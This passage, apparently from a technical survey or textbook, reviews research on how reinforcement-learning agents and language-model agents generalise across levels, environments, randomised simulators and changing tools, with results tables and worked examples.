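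The ninth agent played about two million levels. If the others played roughly as many episodes, the agent with 16,000 levels played each one more than a hundred times and still learned to play levels it had never seen. Repetition alone does not seem to cause memorisation when there are enough levels that learning to play is easier than memorising each one.

Agents needed many more levels to generalise in mazes. In a version where the agent sees only the 9 × 9 cells around it, agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92 per cent of them and 68 per cent of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99 and 87 per cent. The gap between training and new mazes disappeared only with 128,000 training mazes.

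Variety can also improve performance on the training levels. In a harder game related to CoinRun, with coins scattered over platforms, the training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an accidental curriculum, in which the easy levels in a large set teach skills needed for the hard ones.

They also found noise more helpful than Zhang and colleagues did in their maze experiments. With 500 CoinRun levels, replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones raised the held-out score more than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that they tried, though the runs with random actions lasted twice as long. They expect the benefit to vary considerably between environments.

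Results from one game are weak evidence, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) built Procgen, a collection of sixteen games described in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. The games' generators vary the layout, the look of objects, and where and when they appear. Agents trained for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. They overfit strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

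Another of their experiments copies the way researchers usually train agents on Atari. The agent always starts at the same first level and moves on to the next when it succeeds, so the order of levels never changes. In most games, agents became good at the first several levels, but tests with the levels in shuffled order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game.

*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports results from a 2020 competition on the sixteen games and four secret ones, with 8 million training steps per game. On a scale from about 0 to 1, the organisers' baseline scored 0.20 after training on 200 levels and 0.37 with no limit on levels. The winning team scored 0.61 and 0.77, though teams could enter different programs for the two tests. Better methods trained on 200 levels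 therefore scored much higher than the baseline trained on unlimited levels. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200, so learning fast and learning from few levels are somewhat different skills.

### What the agent still does not know

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that the usual advice in ordinary machine learning, to fit the training data well and hope that the fit carries over, can fail for agents even when the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels.

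They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of all the enclosures, which works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that always marks the right enclosure. The robot can memorise every map in the training zoos and never go wrong, so training favours the map. In a new zoo, the map is the worse choice unless the robot reads more than 95 per cent of unfamiliar maps correctly.

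The toy shop would have the same problem if each page view reduced the reward slightly. The replay agent never needs to look at a listing, so it would earn slightly more in training than the matching agent, and the update would make the model less likely to check listings.

Ghosh and colleagues make this precise with what they call an epistemic POMDP, a partially observable decision process whose hidden part is the agent's own ignorance. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the training levels have revealed. Many environments $\mathcal{M}$ fit that evidence, and $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$ says how plausible each of them is. At the start of an episode, chance picks one of these environments and does not tell the agent which. The expected return of a policy $\pi$ in this game is

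$$J_{\text{po}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[\, J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D} \,\right]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is the return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior beliefs $P(\mathcal{M})$ are right, this is exactly the return to expect at test time. So the agent faces hidden information even in a game that shows everything on screen. The map does show where the otters are, but the agent is unsure how to read it.

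This changes the best policy. In one of their experiments, the agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses what it is until it gets the answer right, losing a point for each wrong guess. When an agent trained with a standard learning algorithm guessed wrong, it repeated that guess for the rest of the episode. Training had not discouraged this, because the agent's first guess was right on the training pictures.

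Suppose the agent should be 80 per cent sure that a new picture shows a shirt and 20 per cent sure that it shows a coat. If it always says "shirt", then one time in five it goes on losing points until time runs out. If it says "shirt" and then "coat", it makes 0.2 wrong guesses on average. An agent that cannot remember its guesses has to randomise. Guessing label $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ takes $1/\pi(y) - 1$ wrong guesses on average when $y$ is right, so the expected number is

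$$\sum_y p(y)\left(\frac{1}{\pi(y)} - 1\right)$$

This is smallest when $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p(y)}$. Here that means saying "shirt" two thirds of the time, which gives an average of 0.8 wrong guesses.

The best policy for new levels generally uses what has happened so far in the episode. It may even include actions that are not the best choice in any single environment the agent considers possible. For example, the agent may look through windows, although in any particular zoo it would be better to walk straight to the otters. Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere is not a substitute, because the right amount depends on how unsure the agent ought to be in each situation.

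Ghosh and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. Four networks each train on their own random resample of the levels, with a penalty for differing from the policy that combines them. With 200 training levels, this method beat the standard algorithm PPO on held-out levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the Maze game to 50 training levels, PPO's held-out return fell during training until it was below the untrained network's. The new method avoided this decline.

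More training levels rule out more of the candidate environments, which reduces the need for such caution. However, they can only rule out environments that would have produced different levels.

### Regularities built into the generator

Every CoinRun level has its coin at the far right, so an agent that solves 98 per cent of new levels may still be pursuing the proxy goal of reaching the right-hand end. The generator has more than four billion seeds, but testing on all of them would not reveal this. Later researchers discovered it only by moving the coin.

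Transfer can depend heavily on the level generator. In Frogs, an arcade game in which the player crosses roads and rivers, Justesen and colleagues found that agents learned nothing from generated levels at full difficulty. So they started with the easiest levels, raising the difficulty setting by 0.01 after each win and lowering it by 0.01 after each loss. The resulting agents won 57 per cent of new generated levels at full difficulty but none of the five human-designed levels. Testing only on held-out levels from the same generator would have missed this failure. In another game, Solarfox, agents trained in the same way earned 41 per cent of the best possible score on generated levels at full difficulty and between 32 and 53 per cent on the human-designed ones. The difference between the games probably lies in how closely each generator's levels resembled the human-designed ones.

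### Language agents in unfamiliar environments

A language model starts training with far more general knowledge than a network that has only seen CoinRun, so it might need less variety. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five environments: WebShop; SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, a crafting game based on Minecraft; ALFWorld, a set of household chores; and BabyAI, a grid world with simple instructions.

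Within one environment, training on easy tasks carried over well to hard ones. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard by how often the untrained 7B model succeeded. After training on only the easy tasks in an environment, the model's score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5 in WebShop and from 16.0 to 47.4 in TextCraft. Training on easy tasks first and hard ones afterwards often worked best.

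Between environments, little carried over. The table shows the change in score, in points, after training in a single environment:

| Trained on | 3B, same environment | 3B, average of the other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
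| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |

The average gain in environments the model was not trained in is 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger. Results vary widely around these averages, and the score fell in 12 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and test environment. The version of the paper published at ICML, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls the transfer "unstable", where the earlier version called it "weaker". Liu and colleagues also measured losses in transfer between domains.

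Some of the transfer makes sense. Training on SearchQA raised the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 47.1. The untrained model tends to paste the whole request into the search box, while the trained one searches for the key details and picks them out of the results.

The worst loss, where training on BabyAI lowered the 7B model's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3, is harder to explain. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to depend on that list, which would make it a shortcut. But the 3B model trained on the same BabyAI tasks, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4. Dependence on the list can't fully explain the 7B model's loss unless the smaller model didn't come to depend on it too.

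### Training in several environments

Xi and colleagues also trained the 7B model in one environment and then in another, for all twenty ordered pairs. It usually learned the second task about as well as a model trained on that task alone, and forgot little of the first. After training on WebShop and then TextCraft, it scored 82.5 on TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for training on TextCraft alone, and its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. In one of the exceptions, the model trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 75.6 on BabyAI, well below the 88.8 from training on BabyAI alone.

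The scores in the three environments that each model was not trained on matter more for the question of variety. Averaged over the twenty pairs, they were 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training on one environment. A second environment therefore added almost nothing to transfer, even though it also brought extra training.

The order of the training environments mattered more. Training on BabyAI and then SearchQA gave scores of 40.6 on TextCraft and 24.1 on ALFWorld, while the reverse order gave 25.0 and 14.1. Xi and colleagues suggest that moving from an environment with detailed feedback to a stricter one acts as a curriculum. Even with the better order, the ALFWorld score was slightly below the untrained model's 26.6.

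Training on all five environments gave similar results in those five, whether they were used in sequence or mixed at random. Xi et al. conclude that mixing improves the balance across environments. But all five were used for training, so none was left to test transfer.

### Thousands of generated environments

Five environments are very few compared with Procgen, where hundreds of levels were often not enough. Building more by hand is slow, so several groups have used language models to write them.

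In *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2026) turn programming exercises with known solutions into environments. A model splits each solution into small functions that become tools. One exercise is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. In the converted environment, the agent can't see the list, but it has one tool that gives the list's length and the target, another that looks up a single entry, and a third that submits the answer. To check that an environment is solvable, a model writes ten candidate programs using only the tools, and at least one has to pass all the tests. After removing tasks that were too easy, too short or too repetitive, Du and colleagues had about 13,000 environments with more than 80,000 task configurations.

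They trained several models with GRPO and tested them on other benchmarks. The scores for the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New CodeGym environments | 30.1 | 81.0 |
| τ-bench, airline customer service | 26.8 | 31.2 |
| τ-bench, retail customer service | 41.4 | 54.4 |
| τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| ALFWorld | 66.8 | 80.8 |
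| ZebraLogic puzzles | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 70.0 | 71.2 |

The average over the six outside tests rose by 7.3 points, from 42.3 to 49.6. The 7B model gained 2.8 points. Its ALFWorld score rose by 7.7 points on a sample of 50 problems, whereas the 7B model in Xi's experiments lost an average of 1.4 points there after training in one other environment. The two set-ups differ too much for a strict comparison, but the results are at least a hint that training in thousands of environments transfers better than training in one.

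The result resembles the one from Zelda. Scores in new CodeGym environments closely followed the training scores, but a gain of 51 points there came with a gain of 7 on tests outside CodeGym. Du and colleagues did not vary the number of environments, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the 7-point gain comes from having 13,000 of them. It does show that more environments are not automatically better, since training on the unfiltered collection gave an average of 46.2 on the outside tests, compared with 49.6 for the filtered one.

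Reinforcement learning was not the only cause of the improvement either. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 successful trajectories from a stronger model raised the outside average to 47.9, most of the way to the 49.6 reached with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the ideal solutions lowered it to 41.3.

Other collections of environments give similar results. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that supervised training in generated environments raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks by 8.7, 4.3 and 11.6 points, averaged over three models. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), EnvScaler used 191 environments, and performance rose steadily with the number of environments. The survey also describes AWM, a set of more than 1,000 environments, each backed by a database.

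### More variety or just more data

A rising curve of this kind is ambiguous because adding environments usually adds tasks and training data too. In *GUI-GENESIS* (2026), for example, agents that operate app screens improved steadily as the number of generated apps grew, but the dataset grew too, and the test tasks were also generated.

In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four different kinds did better on mathematics tests than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. Quantity cannot explain the better result, since the first model trained on fewer problems, but the two sets differ in more than variety.

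*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) kept the total at about 16,000 puzzles and varied only the number of kinds. The untrained model scored 65.9 on a reasoning benchmark. Training raised the score to 75.2 with 400 kinds of 40 puzzles each, 69.9 with 100 kinds of 160, and 71.2 with 25 kinds of 640. Training on 400 kinds clearly did best, but 25 did better than 100, so which kinds are in a small set probably matters as much as how many there are. These are single-answer reasoning puzzles, so the result applies to agents only by analogy.

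He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test on agents. They varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts per task separately. Whenever they varied environments or tasks, they kept the rest of the training equal, with 256,000 pairings of a task and an environment, eight attempts at each and 1,000 updates. They then fitted the curve

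$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty, \qquad L = -\log p_{\text{success}}$$

where $D$ is the quantity varied, $L_\infty$ is the loss that remains however large $D$ gets, and the exponent $\alpha$ says how quickly the rest shrinks. Doubling $D$ multiplies the reducible part by $2^{-\alpha}$:

| What increases | Exponent $\alpha$ | Reducible loss removed by doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as new code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 26% |
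| Structures, such as new tools or graders in the same world | 0.28 | 18% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15 to 17% |
| Attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Seeds or starting states only | 0.07 | 5% |

In their most direct comparison, every agent trained on 64 software-engineering environments with the same computing budget. The agent trained on 64 variants of one repository solved 18.0 per cent of tasks from repositories it had never seen, while the agent trained on eight variants each of eight repositories solved 26.1 per cent. Since the number of environments and the computing budget were the same, the gain must come from the greater variety of underlying repositories.

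New seeds helped the language agents much less than they helped agents in CoinRun, where each seed redraws the whole level. The language agents already had about 10,000 different tasks when the researchers added seeds, so memorisation was probably no longer the main obstacle. The different kinds of variety also depend on one another. He, Chen and colleagues found that adding tasks did almost nothing when there were few environments.

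A generated environment cost about $4.10 and a generated task about $0.18, so new tasks are often better value than new variants of an existing environment. Entirely new environments are still the best buy at up to roughly $40 each, but a real repository with working tests plausibly costs more than that. Generated environments are an imperfect replacement for real ones. Once they outnumbered real ones by about nine to one, success fell 5 per cent below what real environments alone achieved.

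Counting environments also requires deciding when two of them really differ. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) objects that the usual measures compare task descriptions or subject areas, which may be a poor guide to the abilities a model has to learn. CodeGym's thousands of environments, for example, cover many subjects, but models that reason at length sometimes solved the tasks by reasoning alone once they had all the inputs, without using the tools they were supposed to practise. Converting more exercises in the same way would not have prevented this. Du and colleagues instead changed the task configurations to make the tasks harder to solve without tools.

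## Hidden parameters and changing rules: agents that tolerate change and agents that adapt to it

An agent that can read mazes can see when it is in a new one, but some changes are hidden. A puck that slides further than usual looks like any other puck, and a tool that now expects dates in another format may still have the same name. As with the delivery fee in the toy shop, the agent must either find out what has changed or settle for behaviour that works reasonably well across the possibilities. Roboticists have long used both approaches, because a simulator never matches the real robot exactly and nobody knows all of its errors in advance.

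### Training on a range of simulators

Let $\mu$ stand for the simulator's adjustable parameters, such as masses, friction and delays. Domain randomisation draws $\mu$ from a fixed distribution $\rho$ and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim \rho}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \pi, \mu)}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode that policy $\pi$ plays under parameters $\mu$. The formula has no term for the real world. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually bring the simulator close to the real system first and then randomise around it, so that the range of parameters should include those of the real system.

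Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, randomised only what the camera sees. They trained a network to locate an object on a table using crude, unrealistic simulated pictures. Every picture had new random colours, gradients or chequered patterns on all its surfaces, new lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distracting objects. The network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on real photographs, and a robot using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

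Accuracy fell markedly with fewer than 1,000 textures. The training also protected only against the kinds of variation it included. When Tobin and colleagues left distracting objects out of training, the average error for an object alone on the table hardly changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but with other objects nearby it rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A network can score well in simulation and still have this kind of weakness. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI researchers trained a similar network to estimate a cube's orientation. Without randomisation, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

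These networks only had to ignore irrelevant variation. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) formalises this by dividing each image's properties into relevant ones $x$, such as the object's position, and irrelevant ones $e$, such as its texture. If the right answer does not depend on $e$, minimising the average error over random values of $e$ encourages the network to ignore $e$. Friction can't be ignored in this way, because the right push depends on it.

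### Compromise and adaptation

Suppose an agent steers a cart for 20 steps. At each step a light points left or right, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if the cart moves that way. In half of the episodes the two buttons are swapped, and nothing on the screen shows this.

An agent without memory can only choose how often to press the button that matches the light. If it does so with probability $q$, its expected reward per step is

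$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. It earns 10 out of 20 on average, and no amount of training will improve that. An agent with memory can press a button, watch which way the cart goes and use what it has learned. It earns half a point on average from the test and 19 points from the remaining steps, or 97.5 per cent of the maximum.

The size of this advantage depends on the training distribution. If the buttons are the wrong way round in only one episode in ten, the memoryless agent can act as if they never were and earn 18 points, while the agent that tests earns 19.9. Testing adds 1.9 points instead of 9.5, so the agent has much less incentive to learn to test during training.

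Real compromises are rarely this poor. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target. Their simulator randomised 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm segment, which ranged from a quarter of its default to four times its default. Most parameters stayed constant for an episode, but the delay between actions and the sensor noise changed at every step. One policy had an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from step to step.

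| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomisation, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomisation, sees the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomisation, LSTM | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The policies clearly needed randomisation to work. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. The policy with memory succeeded in 25 of 28 trials and the memoryless one in 8 of 12, a difference that could be due to chance, although the policies rank in the same order in simulation. The memoryless policy probably did so well because its inputs included the puck's position and speed, and it could correct a bad push with another one. A memoryless agent can't recover this way in the cart task, because it makes the same mistake at every step.

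Peng and colleagues also retrained the LSTM policy with one kind of randomisation switched off at a time. Its success rate on the real arm fell to 64 per cent with fixed arm masses and 48 per cent with fixed puck friction. It fell furthest with a fixed delay between actions, to 29 per cent, and with no sensor noise, to 25 per cent. The delay and the noise change at every step, so an agent cannot measure them once and rely on the result. Even a policy with memory therefore has to tolerate some variations and adapt to others.

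### Widening the ranges automatically

The designer still has to choose $\rho$. Narrow ranges may exclude the real-world values, and wide ones make the task harder to learn. The OpenAI researchers automated the choice with automatic domain randomisation (ADR). ADR draws each parameter $\lambda_i$ from a uniform distribution between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. Both limits start at a value measured on the real robot, so at first there is only one environment.

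From time to time the algorithm sets one parameter to one of its limits, draws all the others as usual and records how well the policy does. After enough such episodes it averages the results. If the average is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves that limit outwards by a fixed step, and if it is below a lower threshold, the algorithm moves the limit back in. The overall breadth of the ranges is

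$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters. An increase of 0.69 in $\mathcal{H}$ means that the ranges have doubled in width, on a geometric average.

The researchers first tested ADR on a robot hand that turns a block to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row. They ran ten trials of each policy on the real hand.

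| Training | Breadth $\mathcal{H}$ | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | at most −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longest and largest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-set ranges and the one trained with ADR for 13.8 days, because both trained for the same time with the same settings. They score almost equally in simulation, but the ADR policy does five times as well on the real hand. The other ADR rows differ in both training time and breadth, so they don't isolate the effect of breadth.

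Manually set ranges can also go out of date. An earlier policy averaged 18.8 successes when the team first published it, but 4.0 when they reran it after changing the hand and its surroundings.

The team then gave the hand a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the policy carried out the movements. A full scramble took 43 movements. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 before it failed, while the best ADR policy averaged 26.8 and finished the scramble in two of ten trials. That policy got the angles of the faces from sensors built into the cube. When the angles were estimated from camera images instead, it averaged 12.8 movements and never finished. Its training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months.

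Gradual widening also made learning faster. When the team trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges that ADR had reached, those given wider ranges took longer to learn, and all of them improved more slowly than the policy trained with ADR.

### Signs that the hand adapts

A robust compromise could also explain these results, so the researchers looked for evidence that the policy was learning about the particular cube and hand in front of it. The policy had an LSTM, and the policy's weights did not change during the tests. In 10,000 simulated trials, flips of the cube became faster after the first, levelling off at about 4 seconds, 1.6 seconds faster than the first flip. When the researchers erased the LSTM's memory mid-trial, the next flip was slow again.

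To see what the policy had stored, they also used a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy was close to chance at the start of an episode but soon rose above 80 per cent. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50 to 60 per cent, perhaps because mass matters less for turning a cube slowly.

In the block task, the accuracy of these guesses about size rose with the breadth of training, from 68 per cent for the narrowest ADR ranges to 83 per cent for ranges close to the widest. The researchers argue that, with enough environments, a network of limited capacity cannot store a separate solution for each, so it learns a procedure for identifying the one it is in. The wider ranges came with longer training here too, but the result fits the cart example, in which testing is more useful when the hidden parameter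 varies more.

### Rules that change during an episode or during training

In the cart example so far, the buttons stay the same for a whole episode. An agent that tests them once does as well as one that keeps watching, so training does not favour either.

Now suppose the buttons have a 5 per cent chance of swapping between one step and the next. An agent that tests once and trusts the result for the rest of the episode earns 13.9 points on average. One that always goes by the cart's latest movement earns 18.6, because it loses only the step after each swap. Drift within an episode can therefore teach an agent to keep checking.

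This works only if the drift is slow enough for the latest observation to be informative. With a 50 per cent chance of a swap before each step, the last movement doesn't help predict the next, and every agent is back to 10 points. The hidden parameter is then ordinary noise, which an agent can tolerate but not adapt to.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* tests how its policy responds to sudden changes. When the researchers resampled the physical parameters midway through a simulated trial, the hand became slower and failed more often, then recovered. When they disabled a random joint after ten flips, the hand adapted but never performed quite as well as one whose joint had been broken from the start. The researchers suggest that the policy may have "locked in" what it had learned earlier, as an agent that tests only once would. But the hand with the joint broken from the start also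 had ten more flips to learn about the fault, which could explain the gap too, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

Changing the rules between phases of training works differently. Suppose the buttons are normal for the first half of the training run and reversed for the second. Within each half, an agent that is used to the current buttons earns 20 points and an agent that tests them earns 19.5, so training slightly discourages testing. When the buttons change, the score of the agent that relied on habit falls to zero. It doesn't begin to recover if every attempt in a GRPO group fails, and if some succeed by accident, it learns the new habit in place of the old one.

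This kind of nonstationarity is the most likely to cause forgetting or unstable learning, because the same observation requires different actions in different phases. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting when they trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, but those two environments look nothing alike, so one policy can serve both. ADR also changes its distribution throughout training, but as a range widens, the old values remain inside it, so an agent that forgot how to handle them would lose reward.

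### Language agents that can try again

A language agent already has a memory, the text of its conversation so far, but it may lack practice in using that text to learn about its environment. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model to do this with LaMer, a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which training rewards an agent for how well it learns during a task.

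The agent gets up to three attempts at the same task, always from the same starting state. After a failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next attempt begins with that reflection and a record of the previous one in view. Training gives the early attempts credit for later success. The return from step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

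where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return within that attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later attempt $m$, and $N$ is 3. With $\gamma = 0.6$, a failed first attempt that leads to success on the second gets 0.6 of the credit for it. If success comes only on the third, it gets 0.36.

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using the same number of attempts per update. The ordinary method in the table is GiGPO, a relative of GRPO and the strongest of the four they tried. The figures are success rates in per cent:

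| Task | Ordinary, first attempt | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The ordinary agent gains little from a second or third attempt. The LaMer agent does worse on the first attempt in MineSweeper and WebShop but learns from its failures, much as the cart agent gives up half a point to test the buttons. A customer who needs the first purchase to be right would be better off with the ordinary agent.

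Only some of the improvement can come from discovering hidden facts. In MineSweeper the mines are hidden, and an agent that has hit one can avoid that square next time. Sokoban shows the whole board from the start, so the gain there must come from correcting failed plans.

Some of the skill carried over to unfamiliar tasks. After training on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, the LaMer agent did better than the ordinary agent on two new kinds. It succeeded in 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1 per cent for the ordinary agent, and in 50.2 per cent of tasks with two objects to put away, compared with 36.0 per cent. Training the LaMer agent took about twice as long, because the three attempts have to happen one after another.

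### Tools that no longer match their instructions

Software updates are a common hidden change for language agents. The agent's instructions describe the old version of a tool, but the server runs a new one. In *Learning Evolving Tools for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents for this situation with a method called ToolEVO.

GPT-4 randomly changed the names, parameters and response formats of a set of tools for answering questions from databases. This produced two changed sets, one for training and one held out for testing. The prompt always described the original tools. If the agent called a tool that no longer existed, the server returned an error message recommending its replacement.

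To collect training data, the model searched through many possible sequences of calls, reflecting on its errors and writing updated descriptions of tools it had managed to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on about 30,000 sequences. For comparison, they collected sequences with the same search method on the unchanged tools and fine-tuned another copy on those. These are the percentages of easy questions answered correctly:

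| Model and training | Original tools | Changed tools from ToolEVO's training | Held-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, no tool training | 35.5 | 31.5 | 10.7 |
| Llama3-8B, unchanged tools | 70.2 | 37.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 | 66.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2-7B, no tool training | 48.2 | 41.5 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, unchanged tools | 68.8 | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, ToolEVO | 70.7 | 68.7 | 65.3 |

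Training on unchanged tools nearly doubled Llama's score on those tools, but most of the gain disappeared when the tools changed. Qwen lost all of its gain on the first changed set. The ToolEVO models kept most of their performance even with changes they had never seen, so they had learned more than just one new set of names. With ToolEVO, Llama lost only 3.5 points on the original tools and Qwen lost nothing.

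Recovering from errors seems to matter most. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed reflection on badly formed calls, the Llama model's score on held-out changes fell from 61.6 to 41.7. Removing the updated tool descriptions lowered it only to 55.4.

The experiment makes adaptation fairly easy, though, because the error message points to the replacement. An agent whose tool silently started returning prices in another currency would get no such help. Adaptation is easier still when the prompt announces the tool changes, as when designers apply domain randomisation to tool calls, because the agent only has to read the prompt.

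### A model that chooses its next training levels

ADR uses a fixed rule to choose what to change, whereas Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Trainee to Trainer*, let the model being trained choose. The task is to plan routes for several characters across a frozen lake so that they avoid holes and one another. Training used two characters on grids from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, and tests used three to five characters.

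After each of the first two training rounds, the model received a summary of its failures on each grid size. For the next round, it then set each size's share of the training examples, the share of squares with holes, and the share of examples in which someone has to wait. It could not change the reward, the test or the total of 4,000 examples.

With three characters, the resulting model produced valid routes in 51.7 per cent of tests, compared with 40.4 per cent for a model trained on one fixed configuration. The rates were 33.1 and 26.7 per cent with four characters, and 18.7 and 15.1 per cent with five. When an untrained copy of the model chose the configurations, the success rate with three characters was lower, at 45.2 per cent. At first, this copy put all the training examples into the four smallest grid sizes.

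The gains may be somewhat overstated. The fixed configuration was chosen at random, not designed by an expert. Chen, Li and colleagues also tried six versions of the information given to the designer and chose the one that did best on the test problems. This choice matters, because when they added details of the reward and the training algorithm, success with three characters fell to 38.8 per cent, below the rate for the fixed configuration.

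The failed versions show the risk of changing the training distribution too much. Some changed nearly every setting between rounds, and the model then got worse on small grids it had already mastered. The best version kept most settings the same. It limited the largest grids to 5 per cent of the examples, then 3 per cent, and trained the model slightly more on 7 × 7 grids, where it was close to succeeding. Other methods look for useful levels by estimating regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own.

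The grid and its holes are visible in every problem, so this kind of variation has little to do with hidden parameters. It improves planning but does not train the model to test its surroundings.

### What low regret implies about knowledge

An agent that copes with many changes presumably knows something about how its world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, a score that depends on the decision and the environment. A shift changes a variable's value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant, or applies a random mixture of such changes.

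Suppose the agent is told which shift has occurred and has regret of at most $\delta$ under every such shift. Then, for almost all decision problems of this kind, its choices are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the utility. Each probability in the model is wrong by at most $\gamma(\delta)$, where $\gamma(0) = 0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. An agent with no regret must therefore have learned the exact model. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under such shifts.

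The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. For example, suppose an agent decides each morning whether to pack an umbrella and earns 1 if the choice suits the weather. It is told that a roof will keep the rain off on a random share $p$ of days. If it would otherwise get rained on with probability $q$, it now gets rained on with probability $(1-p)\,q$, and it should stop packing the umbrella when this falls below one half. If it stops at $p = 0.375$, then $q = 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8$. The agent's choices alone therefore show that it expects rain on 80 per cent of days.

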